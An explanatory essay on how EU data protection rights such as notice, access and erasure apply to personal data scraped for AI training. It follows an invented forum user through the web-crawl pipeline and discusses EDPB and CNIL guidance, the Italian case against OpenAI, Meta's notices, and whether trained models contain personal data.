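# Individual data rights at the scale of AI training, and the collective alternatives

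## How personal data enters AI training, and the rights people hold over it

The main law governing what organisations in the European Union may do with information about people is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. That person is the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) explain in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that the data subject has rights and the controller has obligations. People can ask a controller what data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected, have data deleted and object to its use.

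Individual data rights work tolerably well with a bank or a hospital, which keeps a named file on each customer or patient. AI developers, by contrast, train language models and image generators on billions of pages and pictures from the open web, many of them about people the developers have never dealt with.

### One forum post

In an invented example, Ida Brandsma posts on an open beekeeping forum in 2017, offering her hives to anyone who wants them because a sting put her in hospital. The post includes her name, her town (Groningen), her e-mail address and a fact about her health. Health data is one of the "special categories" that Article 9 of the GDPR generally bars controllers from processing, with a narrow exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves.

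The forum's operator is the controller for what it does with its members' data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, restates the rule that a platform must inform people when it obtains their data in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Ida has an account on the forum, and the operator has her address. She can write to the operator and delete the post.

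Web scraping is the automated collection of content from websites. One of the largest public collections belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2007. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in a single monthly crawl. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that AI companies train chatbots on the archive. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages not to collect, but this doesn't remove pages it has already copied. Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so the organisation drops removed addresses from later crawls and hides them from its public search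 tools. If Ida deletes her post in 2020, the archive still holds the 2017 copy. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that The Atlantic found many New York Times articles still in the archive after a removal request of July 2023.

Who the controller is at this stage depends on the arrangement. The fullest treatment is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 30 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). A firm that scrapes on an AI developer's documented instructions may be only a "processor", a kind of contractor, in which case the developer is the controller. Two organisations that decide the purposes and means together are joint controllers. If a developer uses a dataset that someone else has already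 scraped, each is responsible for its own processing, and the scraper is not in principle responsible for the re-use. The EDPB does not address data brokers that scrape only to supply others, so the position of an archive like Common Crawl remains rather unclear.

A dataset curator, also a controller if the GDPR applies to it, next cleans the raw archive by removing web code, duplicates and low-quality pages, and stores the rest in a uniform format. Most of this is quality control, and plenty of personal data gets through. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, an open training corpus of 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words), holds about 12.6 million e-mail addresses, which could well include Ida's. The estimate comes from running pattern detectors over the corpus and correcting for false alarms with a hand-checked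 sample.

Personal data can remain in AI training sets even after curators try to protect it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. CommonPool's curators had added a face-blurring tool, but the paper estimates from the sample that the tool misses at least 100 million images of real faces. The sample also contained images of passports, credit cards and birth certificates.

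People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets about 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote, and each downloader who uses the data for their own purposes is another controller. The curators intended the dataset for academic research, but their licence permits commercial use. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to pass on corrections and deletions to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. When anyone can download a dataset, the curator may not know who the recipients are. A person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a similar image collection, and asked for their removal was told that the hosting website was responsible because the dataset's makers hosted no images.

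One of the downloaders, an AI developer, trains a language model on data that includes Ida's post, and is the controller for that training. Another company may license the model and build a chatbot on it. That company is a controller too, and in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) the EDPB expects it to check that the developer did not unlawfully process personal data to build the model.

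If somebody asks the chatbot who Ida Brandsma is, it might repeat her post or wrongly describe her as a commercial honey producer. Either answer can be personal data, because the definition does not require information to be accurate. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, states in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) that the user, not the provider, is responsible for an answer that derives from details the user typed in rather than from the model's "memory".

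By this point at least five organisations have been controllers of Ida's data. She has heard of one.

### What a model keeps

A model's parameters, often called weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. It repeats this across the whole training set. The finished model consists of the resulting numbers and runs without the training text.

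A clerk could look up Ida's entry in a database and change or delete it, but the model has no entry for her. Her post changed the model's parameters, but every other training document changed the same parameters. The CNIL calls each item's contribution "diffuse" and says that methods for tracing it are still a research topic. Some simpler techniques are exceptions. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, stores some of its training examples.

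Yet a language model that can write new sentences can also sometimes reproduce specific items from its training data, which is called memorisation. Subramani and colleagues tested this with 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile. They gave models trained on that corpus up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item and checked whether the model continued with the exact item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. For e-mail addresses alone, the largest model reproduced nearly 20%.

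These models are small and old by current standards, and the corpus had not gone through the filtering that some later developers apply, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial chatbot. What such tests measure is also disputed. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) argues that a prompt may already give away much of the answer. If the preceding text reads "Ida Brandsma" and names her employer, a model could guess her work address without ever having seen it. The phone number results in the Subramani test are consistent with this, since a phone number can't be guessed from a name and the largest model got only 3% to 5% of them right. But strings of digits may also simply be harder to memorise.

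Estimates for training text in general range from 0.1% to 10%. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), these are averages that depend on the model, the dataset and the extraction method. They reveal little about whether a model has memorised a particular post. Nolte and colleagues point out that models are more likely to memorise text that recurs often in the training data, so a press release copied across hundreds of sites is more likely to be memorised than a single message about beehives. Usually, one can say only that a model may have memorised a particular person's data, and this uncertainty contributes to a dispute among authorities and scholars over whether the model itself counts as personal data.

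### The rights, article by article

The GDPR's third chapter contains the rights that matter here.

| Right | Article | What it gives the person |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 13, 14 | The controller must say who it is, what it is doing with the data and why. Article 13 applies when it collects from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as in scraping. |
| Access | 15 | Confirmation of whether the controller processes their data, a copy of it, and available information on where it came from and who received it. |
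| Rectification | 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data. |
| Erasure | 17 | Deletion on certain grounds, for instance when the processing was unlawful or an objection has succeeded. |
| Objection | 21 | An end to processing that rests on legitimate or public interest, for reasons tied to the person's own situation, unless the controller shows compelling grounds to go on. |

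A person can exercise these rights through a spoken or written request, and the controller normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. In the CNIL's view, the rights cover both the training dataset and the model, unless the model is anonymous. The chapter also contains a right to data portability, but it depends on consent or a contract, and a scraper has neither.

### Why scraping rests on legitimate interest

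Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is the one most people would think of, but regulators regard it as unworkable for scraping, because the developer has no relationship with the people whose pages it collects and most probably cannot identify them, let alone ask each of them beforehand. The EDPB says that neither posting on an open page nor the absence of a robots.txt file amounts to consent to scraping. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, arrives at legitimate interest by elimination, arguing that indiscriminate collection logically rules out consent and that no contract or legal obligation ties a developer to every internet user.

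Article 6(1)(f) allows processing without consent for a legitimate interest, on three conditions. First, the controller or a third party must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, which it is not if a less intrusive method would work equally well. Third, the interests and rights of the people whose data is processed must not override the interest pursued.

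Most of the argument is over the last condition, the balancing test, and much of it depends on what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's examples, users can expect scraping on an open platform that doesn't ban it and tells them it may occur, but not on a platform that blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training. Ida's forum in 2017 probably fitted neither example. Safeguards also count. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator cannot rely on legitimate interest at all if it takes no protective measures. A text developer generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people manifestly made public, keeps out copyrighted works, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easier for people to use their rights.

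Ruschemeier doubts that the balancing test can work at this scale, because mass scraping makes it almost impossible to identify the individual interests it is supposed to weigh. Regulators excuse developers from asking permission because developers cannot reach the people concerned, yet regulators then rely on those same people to exercise their rights afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) marks up the changes to the GDPR that the European Commission has proposed, which include a provision on AI.

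People outside the EU can start with weaker rights. Hong and colleagues compare the GDPR with state laws in California and Oregon. California gives residents rights to know what a business holds, to correct and delete it, and to opt out of its sale or sharing, but only against for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. Oregon gives similar rights, but it has no revenue threshold and includes nonprofits. Both laws exclude "publicly available" information, which covers much of what people have chosen to make public. The GDPR has no such general exemption. If Ida had lived in Sacramento, California's law might well not have covered her post.

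### What the rights take for granted

Ruschemeier observes that the GDPR's design assumes that individuals are identifiable and that a controller can attribute data to them.

Notice depends on the controller being able to contact the person, and the other rights depend on notice, since Ida will not object to training she has never heard of. Her post includes her address, but most posts contain no address, or only a username.

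To answer an access request, the developer has to find Ida's post among billions of documents. Article 11 does not require it to collect or keep extra information just to make this possible. If it cannot identify her, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply until she provides enough information to identify her, such as the username she posted under or the text of the post.

Correction and deletion require a record that somebody can separate from the rest, and so does objection once the data is in use. A developer that still has its training set can delete Ida's post from it, but the EDPB accepts that, with present techniques, nobody can easily remove personal data from a trained model. The CNIL's remedy is to delete the post from the dataset and retrain the model, where the cost to the developer is not disproportionate.

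## Notice: telling people that their data has been collected

The developers that trained on Ida Brandsma's beekeeping post took it from a web crawl and never dealt with her, so Article 14 of the GDPR governs the notice they owe her.

### What Article 14 requires

A developer following the article to the letter would write to Ida to say who it is and how to contact it. It would explain why it wants her data and on which legal basis. Since that basis is almost always legitimate interest, it would also have to say what the interest is. It would list the categories of data it holds (her name, her e-mail address, something about her health), who else will receive them, whether they will leave the EU and how long it will keep them. It would name the source and say whether it was publicly accessible. It would explain her rights, including the rights to object and to complain to a data protection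 authority.

Article 13 covers data that people hand over themselves. It does not require the notice to state the source or categories of the data, presumably because people know what they gave and to whom, whereas Ida does not.

The developer must notify Ida within a reasonable period, and at the latest a month after it obtains her data. If it contacts her or passes the data on sooner, it must notify her by the time it does so. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell her before it starts. The timing matters because a model released in the autumn may be trained on pages scraped in January. Ida would hear in February, possibly before training began, when the developer could still leave her post out.

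Every controller owes its own notice, so a developer that downloads somebody else's collection cannot leave the job to the scraper.

Three of Article 14's four exceptions rarely help a developer. They apply when the person already has the information, when a law specifically provides for the collection, or when professional secrecy covers the data. Developers rely on the fourth, Article 14(5)(b), which lifts the duty where informing people "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort".

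### When a developer need not write to anyone

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026, give the most detailed official reading of this exception for AI training. The consultation closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only version 1, so the text may change. The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI or use a dataset that someone else scraped for that purpose. About three of its 22 pages deal with notice. In the rest, the EDPB covers who the controller is, the legal basis, accuracy and sensitive data, and asks developers to collect less data, for instance by skipping sites that block crawlers or that mainly minors use, and by filtering out details such as phone numbers.

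To use the exception, a developer has to weigh the effort of informing people against how not knowing would affect them. The EDPB says developers should consider the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards they have adopted. Old data counts in the developer's favour, probably because people move and their contact details go out of date. Safeguards count because they reduce the effect on people of not knowing.

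The number of people is an odder factor. Notifying a million people takes more effort than notifying a thousand, but failing to notify a million also does more harm. If the effort and the harm per person stay about the same, the number of people cancels out. Scale would matter if it made each person harder to reach, for example because the developer had to trace them from usernames. The EDPB does not explain whether it means the number itself or this added difficulty. In practice, the factor is likely to favour developers who collect data on the most people.

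In one EDPB example, a developer collects social media pages and forum discussions going back twenty years, with no direct identifiers. The pages may concern thousands or millions of people, and the developer has no link to them and no way to contact them. The EDPB accepts that informing each of them would take disproportionate effort. The developer instead publishes the information on its website and takes measures such as leaving out pages that directly identify people. In another example, a company wants to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on narrower material. It uses two years of discussions among a closed group of 5,000 people and has their full names, e-mail addresses and participant IDs. It must inform each of them.

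Few people would dispute either result. But the examples differ in size, age, identifiability and means of contact, so they don't settle which of these decides a case in between, such as Ida's post. Like the data on the closed group, the post gives her name and address, but it dates from 2017 and sits in a crawl of billions of pages. The EDPB wants developers to weigh the dataset as a whole rather than item by item, so it probably doesn't help Ida that she would be easy to reach. A developer that followed the twenty-year example exactly would have dropped her post because it identifies her. The estimated 12.6 million e-mail addresses in the Pile suggest that curators have often been less careful.

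Lawyers also disagree about whether commercial developers can use the exception at all. The EDPB repeats older guidance that controllers should not routinely rely on it unless they are archiving in the public interest, doing research or compiling statistics. Privacy World (2026), the privacy blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, takes this to reserve the exception essentially for those purposes, which commercial model training does not serve. The EDPB's twenty-year example suggests otherwise, because it lets an AI developer use the exception without mentioning research. Privacy World's reading would also mean that much web-scale training breaches Article 14, a conclusion the EDPB does not draw.

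Ida's post contains a fact about her health, and the draft makes notice matter more for such data. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2019 that the ban on processing sensitive data binds a search engine operator only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, the operator had to check a search result when somebody asked. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can cover a developer that collects sensitive data by accident, provided that it filters before collection, deletes what it later finds and stops the model from revealing the rest. The developer should also delete a person's sensitive data when they make a plausible request. Part of Ida's protection therefore depends on her asking. Privacy World objects to the comparison because a search engine can remove one person's result, but a developer cannot take one person out of a trained model.

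### A notice on the developer's own website

A developer that uses the exception must still make the information public, usually in a privacy policy or a separate notice on its website. The EDPB expects everything that an individual notice would contain, including a precise indication of the sources, and the characteristics of the crawler if the developer used one. If a complete list of sources is out of reach, the developer should list as many as it can, describe the types it has left out and give the reasons. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses with the dates of collection, and, for a dataset that came from someone else, a link to the organisation that scraped it. (The EU's AI Act separately requires summaries of training data from providers of general-purpose models.)

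To learn anything from such a notice, Ida would have to think of the company, visit its website, find the policy and recognise her old forum among the sources. A searchable list would give her an answer in a minute, but she would need a reason to search it, and she would have to repeat the search for every other developer. Privacy World describes the website notice as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". It offers no figures for this and is slightly too harsh, because journalists, regulators and campaign groups do read such notices and tell others. Someone who already suspects a particular company can also use one.

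In Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI made a bolder version of the argument for publication. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the company said it had been informing people since 2016 through more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents, including its papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which described training on public internet data. The authority could not see why the people concerned would have looked these up, especially if they did not use ChatGPT. It thought OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's success was unexpected weakened the argument further, since ordinary people were particularly unlikely to consult the publications of a company in such a specialised field.

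The same could be said of any developer's privacy policy, yet the authority regarded the policy as the main place for notice. OpenAI's policy at the time was only in English and gave no information about training. The company also had not clearly stated that it relied on legitimate interest, which the authority thought undermined people's ability to object.

OpenAI told the authority that between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and March 2023 it had received no complaints and no requests from people exercising their rights, and it inferred that users had suffered no harm. A simpler explanation for the silence is that hardly anyone knew their data had been collected. People who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the authority intervened.

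### The campaign that Italy ordered

On 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it suspended the ban subject to nine conditions. One went beyond a better privacy policy and required OpenAI to run an information campaign by 15 May on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the authority. Because nobody could tell whose data OpenAI had, the campaign had to tell everyone that the company had probably collected their data to train its algorithms, and that they could read a detailed notice and ask for deletion on its website.

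On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that a *La Repubblica* supplement had run an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. The company had also bought space in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* and put up a page for users on its site, and it offered to make an educational video with the authority. The authority objected that OpenAI had agreed none of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national television and radio, but in June the authority judged the plans below expectations and unlikely to reach the intended public. OpenAI blamed the short deadline and its lack of marketing staff, and said there had been a misunderstanding.

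In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for the failed campaign. It counted 1.8 million monthly ChatGPT users in Italy in March 2023, but said OpenAI might have trained on data from as much as the whole Italian population. It therefore ordered a new six-month campaign across all the main Italian media, with content that it would approve in advance.

OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign order, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision. The court based its ruling on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, under which the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. It did not consider whether OpenAI had informed people properly. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU until 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority notified it that its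 Irish subsidiary qualified. The Italian authority had already opened formal proceedings by then, but it did not issue its decision until nine months later. The Italian authority argued that the rule did not apply to infringements that were already complete. The court held that only a final decision fixes which authority is competent, so the case should have gone to the Irish authority.

The complaint about notice is therefore undecided. Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the allegations to pass to the Irish regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the record in its full title as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". OpenAI never had to run the six-month campaign, so the case does not show whether such a campaign can inform people whom a developer cannot contact directly.

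### When the company has everyone's address

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can notify people much more easily than a scraper can, because it trains on public posts by its own account holders and can reach them by e-mail and inside its apps. ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* reports that Meta said in June 2024 that it had sent European users two billion notifications and e-mails since 22 May, explaining its plans and linking to an objection form. Campaigners count at least 274 million users in the EU, so that would be about seven messages each, or somewhat fewer if Meta's total included other European countries.

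People don't always read the notices they are sent. The available evidence comes from noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, a sample noyb calls representative. Among Instagram users, 40% remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the e-mail. The share of respondents who remembered Meta informing them rose with age, from 21% of those aged 16 to 30 to 48% of those over 60.

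noyb found that 73% of people had heard of the plans, but even among the over-60s, fewer than half remembered a message. Many of those who knew must therefore have found out some other way, most likely from the news. noyb points out that companies with less press coverage would probably do worse.

noyb had an interest in low figures. It had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, which it valued at about €137 billion on the assumption of €500 per user. Its legal argument is that people who never heard of the training could not have expected it, and reasonable expectations weigh heavily in the legitimate interest test. (The EDPB goes further and says that meeting the notice duties does not by itself make a use of data something people can expect.) noyb gives neither the wording of the questions nor the dates of the fieldwork. Its survey appeared more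 than a year after Meta's two billion messages, so respondents may have been thinking of a later round. Some will also have seen a notification and forgotten it.

The arithmetic is also inconsistent. noyb says that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard of the change. That is exactly 25% of 274 million, whereas 27% would be 74 million. Both figures depend on the assumption that the rest of the EU resembles Germany. On the same page, noyb also says that "almost two thirds" had heard of the change, which would leave more than 90 million unaware.

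Even allowing generously for all this, the survey suggests that many users did not remember being told, although the company can contact them directly and says it sent them billions of messages. E-mails and in-app notifications do not reach people who have no account but appear in other people's posts. Negri (2025) reported that in April 2025 the Italian authority published its own reminder that these people could object too.

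### If every developer wrote

Suppose every controller had Ida's address and sent her the notice that Article 14 describes. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

| Sender | Organisations | Notices a year from each | Notices to Ida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that scrape the web themselves | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Curators of public datasets | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Firms that train on a downloaded dataset | 500 | 1 | 500 |
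| Total | 570 | | 620 |

Ida would receive about twelve notices a week. At three minutes each, reading them would take her 31 hours a year. The total depends mostly on how many firms download ready-made data, and 500 may be far too low an estimate, because people had downloaded CommonPool and its subsets about 2.2 million times. With 5,000 such firms, she would get 5,120 notices a year and need 256 hours to read them.

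The exception for people who already have the information would reduce the total slightly. A developer that returned to the same forum for the same purpose might not have to notify her again, which would halve the first row and leave 570 notices. The exception would not reduce the rest, because they come from different organisations and each must send her its own notice. Many would also look like phishing, because they would be unexpected e-mails from companies she has never heard of, mentioning a bee sting from 2017.

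To send these notices, all 570 organisations would have to keep Ida's e-mail address and a record linking it to her post. But the EDPB advises developers to filter out personal details that software can recognise by their format. A developer that follows this advice and removes e-mail addresses can no longer write to her.

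## Access: finding one person in a training set or a model

Ida Brandsma can also ask the developer for access herself under Article 15, but the developer will have trouble finding her post. Access requests were the largest single subject of complaints to the data protection authorities of the UK (37%) and Ireland (42%) in 2022, according to *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing*, a post on the OECD's AI website from before the EU adopted its AI Act. The post argues that a company can't refuse a request merely because it uses AI, although a demand for a copy of the whole model could be excessive.

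### Article 11 and what it costs the requester

The developer has to check that the person writing is Ida, since otherwise anyone could get her data. It also has to work out which documents in its corpus are about her. A bank can do both with a customer number, but a developer that scrapes the web has no such number for the people whose data it collects.

Under Article 11, a controller does not have to keep extra data just to identify people. A controller that relies on this article must show that it cannot identify the person making the request and, where possible, tell them so. The rights in Articles 15 to 20 then no longer apply. The right to object in Article 21 still does, but Article 12(2) lets a controller refuse an objection on the same ground.

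Without a rule like this, developers would have to keep people's names to look them up by name. The CNIL says, for example, that an organisation that blurs the faces in an image dataset does not have to keep the original pictures in case somebody asks for theirs.

The GDPR doesn't say what form the extra information that restores the rights must take. The CNIL suggests a username or a copy of the image or file in question, and recommends that developers say in advance what would help. Ida would do best to send the address of the web page, because the CNIL says that developers who scrape the web must keep the addresses of the pages they collect. But she deleted the post in 2020 and may no longer have the address, though she probably remembers her username. If she has also posted on a health forum under another name, she can ask about those posts only by telling the developer that both accounts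 are hers, which it may not have known.

By the end of her access request, she may have sent the company her name, home town, two usernames and some proof of identity, which together form a more organized record of her than anything in the corpus.

### A search for Jan de Vries

Ida's name is fairly rare. Suppose Jan de Vries, a retired bus driver from Groningen who posted on the same forum, also sends a request. Thousands of Dutch men share his name. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

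Of the five billion web pages and captioned images in the developer's corpus, 60 concern this Jan. His full name appears in 25 and "J. de Vries" in another ten. He wrote 12 under the username imkerjan. In eight, other members call him "Jan with the green hives" or something similar. The remaining five are photographs of a club outing, with captions that don't name him.

| Search | Documents returned | About him | About other people | His documents missed |
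|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 40,000 | 25 | 39,975 | 35 |
| Full name and "Groningen" | 300 | 20 | 280 | 40 |
| Full name and "Groningen", or his username | 312 | 32 | 280 | 28 |

At two minutes a document, an employee would need 1,333 hours to read the results of the first search. Adding the town to the search cuts this to ten hours but excludes five documents in which Jan never mentions where he lives. Once he supplies his username, the developer finds 32 of the 60.

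An AI developer could have a language model read the documents, which would remove most of the cost. But the model could not tell who wrote a comment signed "Jan de Vries" under a newspaper article if nothing in the comment shows which Jan de Vries it was. And if a person or model wrongly attributes one in twenty of the 280 other documents to him, the reply will contain 14 documents about strangers. Under Article 15(4), a person's copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, so a cautious developer will leave out the doubtful cases, and Jan cannot tell how many.

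Sending the developer a copy of the text may not work either. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, points out in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that cleaning rarely leaves a document in its original form. A search for the whole document may therefore find no match even if its words are in the corpus. In Ida's case, a filter might have removed her e-mail address, so her copy would no longer match the stored version. A search for one distinctive sentence would be more likely to find it.

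Moerel thinks image developers are better placed to find a person's data, because they can compare a picture with those in the dataset. But this works only for pictures the requester already has, and Jan has never seen the photographs of the outing.

The 2025 audit of CommonPool by Hong and colleagues helps show how hard it is to find people in images. Besides identity documents, their sample contained résumés and cover letters, some of which they traced to real people by searching the web. A caption search would miss a scanned passport if the name appeared only in the scan, although anyone who opened the image could read it.

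The curators' blurring software missed a face in an estimated 100 million images, a little under 1% of the pool. Since many of the pictures show no people, the software must have missed a larger share of the images that do contain faces. To find Jan, a developer would need similar software to detect faces, then face recognition to compare each one with a photograph he supplied. Face recognition could not match the blurred faces, and it would have to scan other people's unblurred faces. The CNIL warns that the need to answer requests does not justify overly intrusive methods.

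If the developer finds Jan's data, the CNIL expects it to send him the data, any attached labels and metadata, and the source. A developer that has merged several datasets and can't tell which one a document came from should list them all. A 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU also lets Jan ask for the names of everyone who received his data. The developer may give only categories of recipients if it cannot identify them, for instance because it published the dataset openly.

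### Open and closed corpora

Anyone can do the text part of this search on a training set that its makers have published. Infini-gram, a tool that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, shows how often a phrase occurs in several open corpora, including the Pile, and in which documents. It would find Ida's e-mail address in seconds if the corpus contained it. Because the tool matches exact strings, a search for "Jan de Vries" would miss members' references to "Jan with the green hives", and it could not separate him from others with the same name. A match also doesn't show whether a model trained on the corpus has memorised the passage.

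Searchable corpora create their own privacy risk, because a stranger can use the same tool to look up Ida and read about her bee sting.

The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots do not publish their training data, and outsiders have no equivalent tool. If one of them tells Ida it found nothing, she cannot check whether it searched for her username or only her name. She can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand the details.

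### Whether the model itself contains personal data

Ida may care more about a chatbot that other people use than about the corpus. Article 15 covers the model behind the chatbot only if the model contains personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether such models do.

The data protection authority of Hamburg said in a discussion paper of July 2024 that large language models cannot contain personal data. The Danish authority had taken much the same view in 2023. As Nolte and colleagues summarise the argument, training turns text into abstract mathematical representations and probabilities, and the result resembles a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated conclusions. Critics at the Swiss law firm VISCHER write that, on this view, nobody has a right to access or rectify the model's contents. People can still use their rights over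 what a chatbot built on the model writes about them. Moerel adds that, on the Hamburg and Danish view, a developer's unlawful training does not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

In December 2024 the EDPB rejected such a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, saying that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or get personal data in answer to a query, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Nolte and colleagues call this a very high bar.

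In their own 2025 paper, Nolte and colleagues base their argument on memorisation. They argue that the form in which a model stores information should not matter, because a JPEG file that shows somebody's face is personal data even though people can't read its numbers. It also should not matter that nobody can point to the parameters that hold a given fact, since researchers have repeatedly got models to output training text. They conclude that if personal data can be extracted from a model by reasonable means, the model is personal data, and everyone who downloads, fine-tunes or shares it is processing that data.

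The Hamburg argument is hard to reconcile with this evidence, at least as a claim about all language models. A model that reproduces someone's e-mail address from its training data contains more than a statistical summary. But the memorisation argument applies only to some models and some people. Nolte and colleagues compare training to compression into a ZIP file, but a ZIP file restores everything, whereas a language model reproduces only a small part of its training text word for word. Ida's post is probably not in that part, because it appeared only once.

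When a person asks whether a model contains her data, the developer owes her an answer about the model's contents only if the model is personal data. The developer can't establish that without testing what the model has memorised.

*The right of access to large language models* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, argues instead that the answer depends on who is using the model and for what. A company that uses a model to translate its letters processes the personal data in the letters, but need not worry about any data on Ida in the model. The provider of a general chatbot, which users ask about people, does process any personal data about them in the model. The paper describes any personal data in a model as pseudonymised, meaning that it can be linked to a person only with further information, in this case a prompt that brings it out. On this view, if a company cannot reasonably be expected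 to use such a prompt, then for that company the model contains no personal data.

Nolte and colleagues also compare data in a model with pseudonymised data, but they draw the opposite conclusion because such data remains personal under the GDPR. The position on GDPR reform that EU governments agreed in October 2026 would favour VISCHER's reasoning. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged but adds an article under which pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it. Nobody has yet tested whether a court would treat a model's parameters as pseudonymised data.

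### Asking the model

Suppose that the model does contain personal data. The developer cannot look Ida up in it, so it has to run the model and see what comes out. VISCHER considers four ways to answer her:

- The developer could put standard prompts to the model, such as a request for 500 words about Ida Brandsma.
- It could search its logs for past conversations that mention her and send her those.
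- Ida could write the prompts herself.
- The developer could tell her which of her data was in the training set, or at least where the training data came from.

VISCHER thinks the logs come closest to the purpose of the law, because they show what the company has done with Ida's data. But to find the conversations about her, the developer would have to search other users' chats, and those users have privacy rights too. The logs also don't show what the model might write in the future. If Ida writes the prompts herself, she may get alarming answers that no ordinary user would have triggered. If the developer tells her what the training set contains about her, she may think the model has retained a post that it probably hasn't.

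Standard prompts can also produce invented answers. A model asked for 500 words about Ida Brandsma will often write them whether or not her name appeared in its training data. If it describes a Dutch woman who lives in the north of the Netherlands, that may be a guess based on her surname. The developer would have to compare the answer with the training data to tell memorized details from invented ones, which again requires searching the corpus.

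The CNIL recommends that developers prepare a list of carefully chosen queries, adapt them to what the person has sent, and report the results, including examples of answers that contain the person's data. If the developer still has the training data, it can confirm that it trained on the person's data and that the model may have memorised it. If tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL wants developers to tell people that it is "not impossible" that the model has memorised their data. That is likely to be the accurate answer for most people who appear only a few times in a corpus, but it gives Ida nothing specific to correct or delete.

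### Moerel's objection

Moerel argues that regulators contradict themselves. They require a developer relying on legitimate interest to avoid sources such as health forums, filter out data such as bank transactions, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest immediately after collection. Yet they also insist that people keep their rights over the training data. She asks what those rights would still apply to once a developer has met these requirements.

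Moerel thinks that efforts to make the rights workable make matters worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wants developers to keep traceable records of the personal data they process. Such records would help a developer find Ida, but they would also undo the anonymisation that protected her. Unanswerable requests about training data would also get in the way of requests about a chatbot's output, where a developer can block an answer. She would leave regulators to examine how developers filter their data, using their existing powers to demand information.

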